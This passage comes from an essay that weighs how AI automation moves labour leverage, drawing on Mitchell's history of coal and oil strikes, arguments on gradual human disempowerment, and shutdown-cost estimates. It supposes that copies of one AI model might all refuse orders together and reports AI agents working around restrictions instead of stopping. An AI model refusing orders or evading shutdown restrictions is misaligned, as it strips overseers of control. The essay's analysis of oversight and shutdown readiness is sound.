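Mine owners in the early twentieth century also depended on other people's cooperation to run what they owned. In *Carbon democracy*, Mitchell (2009) argues that this gave coal workers a new kind of political power. Industrial countries got most of their energy from a few coalfields, and it traveled to factories and cities along a small number of railways and canals. Miners, railwaymen and dockers worked at the points where all of this energy had to pass, so they could stop it even though they owned none of it.

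Miners were also hard to supervise. They usually worked in pairs in separate underground chambers and decided where to cut and how much coal to leave to hold up the roof. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries. In Germany, coal strikes in 1889 shocked Kaiser Wilhelm II into supporting labor reforms. Mitchell argues that the threat of such strikes helped push industrial owners and their political allies into accepting welfare programs and universal suffrage.

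In Mitchell's account, oil gave workers less power than coal had. Producing the same amount of energy took fewer workers, and they worked above ground where managers could watch them. Pipelines replaced railways, and a tanker could change course to avoid a port on strike. After the Second World War, American planners helped convert Western Europe from coal to oil, partly to weaken its miners.

Workers could still sometimes stop the flow of oil. In 1948 workers in Iraq shut down K3, a pumping station that supplied fuel to other stations on the pipelines to the Mediterranean, and posted guards so that no gasoline could leave. For two weeks, the company's legal title gave it little control over the station. It regained control by surrounding the station with machine guns and armored cars and cutting off the workers' food. The workers left and marched toward Baghdad, but the police trapped them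 on the way and sent them back to work. Their leaders went to prison.

The British had responded differently to a strike in Palestine in 1936. They put navy engineers in charge of the trains and used Jewish workers to keep Haifa's port and oil refinery open. The Arab strikers lost their leverage as soon as other people could do their jobs.

The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz thinks Mitchell has the history of coal and oil wrong. In an interview with Hardy (2024), in *I più pessimisti erano troppo ottimisti*, he objects that Mitchell compares the oil industry of the 1960s with the coal industry of the early 1900s. Oil only began to take coal's markets in the late 1950s, when miners already used electric cutting machines and American coal mines employed far fewer people than oil fields and refineries. The oil economy also depended on truck drivers, whose union was the most feared in the United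 States between the wars. Pirani (2025), reviewing Fressoz's book on the history of energy, quotes his complaint that Mitchell's admirers show "a paradoxical lack of interest in the history of production."

Coal did not always help workers either. *Coal mining, resource anxieties, and regimes of governance* (Spiro, 2024) introduces a discussion of historian Victor Seow's work on Fushun, a huge mine in Manchuria that Japan controlled for forty years. Workers there held 26 major strikes between 1914 and 1930, but these were short and won little. Managers kept workers under surveillance and moved much of the mining into an open pit, where they could supervise it more closely. Seow also blames mistakes by Communist organizers and a migrant workforce that struggled to unite.

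Fressoz's criticism seriously weakens the claim that oil defeated the miners, but it does less to weaken the claim that miners once had leverage because they ran the system. If he is right, machines had already taken over much of the miners' work before oil took over coal's markets, so their history is closer to the AI case than Mitchell's version suggests. The Fushun case also shows that managers can take away workers' leverage by redesigning the workplace, without replacing the workers or the fuel.

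### Who takes over the operators' position?

If AI systems do the operators' work and reliably obey the owner, the owner gains the leverage that the operators lose. A mine owner in 1900 had to bargain with thousands of people to keep the coal moving, while the owner of an automated power plant could keep it running through a general strike.

The supplier of the AI may gain some of this power instead. OATI runs its software only in data centers that it owns, so it could presumably end the California ISO's access to the agents. The ISO would then go back to 40 hours of analysis a day, which it could manage as long as it still had the analysts. Choi's alarm tool, by contrast, runs its model on the control room's premises. A grid company with this kind of tool depends less on its supplier, although it may still need updates and repairs.

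Maintenance workers could keep some leverage after AI systems replace the operators. Mitchell describes how Iraq's Communist Party concentrated its railway organizers in the one workshop complex that repaired all the country's trains. A ten- to fifteen-day stoppage there would have halted every train in Iraq. The technicians who repair chip factories and cooling systems may have similar leverage until robots can replace them.

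The remaining possibility is that the AI systems themselves gain the leverage the miners had. A miner who wanted to stop the coal supply had to persuade thousands of others to risk their wages, but copies of one AI model would probably respond to the same situation in the same way without any organizing. If a hundred power plants used the same model, every copy might refuse an order, or make the same mistake, on the same day.

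### When competitors don't wait

Owners might stay formally in charge but be unable to refuse AI systems' decisions without putting their companies at risk. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to become faster and better than people at choosing investments and suppliers. A company that insisted on close human oversight would then lose business to companies that didn't, and might eventually fail. Even if a company was willing to pay for human supervisors, they might be unable to keep up with the amount and speed of the work.

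A small difference in growth would be enough to reduce the influence of owners who keep people involved in decisions. Suppose two companies each have half of a market. One leaves all its decisions to AI systems and doubles in size every year. The other has people review the important decisions and takes 15 months to double. After five years the first company has grown 32-fold and the second 16-fold, so the second company's share has fallen from a half to a third. Its owners are much richer than before but have less influence over what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

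Hendrycks and colleagues add that dependence on AI reinforces itself. Once some companies work at the speed of AI, the others need more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. This can happen without anyone seizing power, because each decision to hand over a little more work is sensible on its own.

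Both works rely on reasoning about incentives and include no measurements of how fast such dependence is growing. Their argument applies least to the owners of the strongest chokepoints. ASML has no competitor in EUV machines, so it would not lose customers to a faster company if its managers took an extra week over a decision. A regulated utility with a local monopoly can afford to keep people in its control room, as long as its regulator lets it recover the cost. AI developers and data center companies face much more pressure to rely on AI. So do governments, since a country that removed AI from its armed forces could leave itself open to attack.

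### The price of switching off

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations, airlines canceled thousands of flights, and some banks couldn't serve their customers. These organizations had little in common except the software. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the failure cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

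In an AI-run economy, far more of daily life would depend on the same machines, including hospital care, food deliveries and payments. An owner who suspected that the AI systems were dangerous would have to weigh the certain cost of a shutdown against a harm that might never happen. If a shutdown costs c a day and lasts d days, and the harm it would prevent is H, it is worthwhile only if the probability of that harm is greater than

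cd / H

The United States produces about $88 billion of goods and services a day. The table assumes a three-day shutdown and a possible harm of $1 trillion.

| Share of output that stops | Cost of three days | Lowest probability that justifies a shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $13 billion | 1.3% |
| 50% | $132 billion | 13% |
| 90% | $237 billion | 24% |

At the lowest level of dependence on AI, a responsible owner could act on a suspicion with a one in fifty chance of being right. At the highest, the owner would need a chance of almost one in four, and might not get such strong evidence in time. But a society that relied so heavily on AI would probably also have more to lose from dangerous systems. If those possible losses grew as fast as the losses from a shutdown, the required probability would stay the same.

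An AI shutdown could cause deaths as well as financial losses. Researchers estimated that the 2003 blackout killed about 90 people in New York City, or 11 for every million residents. At that rate, an outage of one or two days across the whole United States would kill about 3,800 people. An AI shutdown might be less deadly than a blackout if the power stayed on, but it could be much worse if it lasted for weeks or if hospitals and food distributors no longer had people who could do the work by hand.

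An owner could limit the harm from a shutdown by turning off only some of the machines, but would need to know which ones serve hospitals and be able to separate them from the rest. If a hospital's scheduling system shares its processors and AI model with an advertising company, the owner may have to stop both or neither.

### Deciding what to build next

Shareholders and governments can exert control without switching anything off. They can refuse to pay for the next data center, or require that it have manual controls and a separate system for hospitals. Refusing to expand doesn't deprive any patient of treatment, and it has the most effect while the economy is growing fast. Governments can also apply the same rules to every company in their territory, so that careful ones don't fall behind their domestic competitors.

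The strength of this reply depends on who controls the money. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Today's shareholders could decline in the same way if newer companies grew from their own profits and never needed outside investors. Shareholders might also hand their investment decisions to AI systems, for the same competitive reasons that lead companies to automate everything else.

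AI that reliably follows instructions would strengthen the owners. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge a similar advantage for governments, since AI officials whose superiors can control them don't take bribes, build up their own power or disobey for reasons of conscience. An owner with such AI systems could watch every plant at once and stop any of them with a single order, which the early mine owners could not do. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would not be enough for each AI system to obey, because competition could still push the whole economy in a direction nobody chose.

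AI systems also can't yet be relied on to obey. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their AI agents had worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Owners therefore have good reason to test whether a shutdown order works before they urgently need it. Power companies could keep manual switches that no software can override, and staff who practice using them. A plant that closed for one day a year to rehearse would lose about 0.3% of its annual output, and less if it held the drill during a scheduled maintenance shutdown. With so little output lost, competition would be a weak reason to skip the drill.
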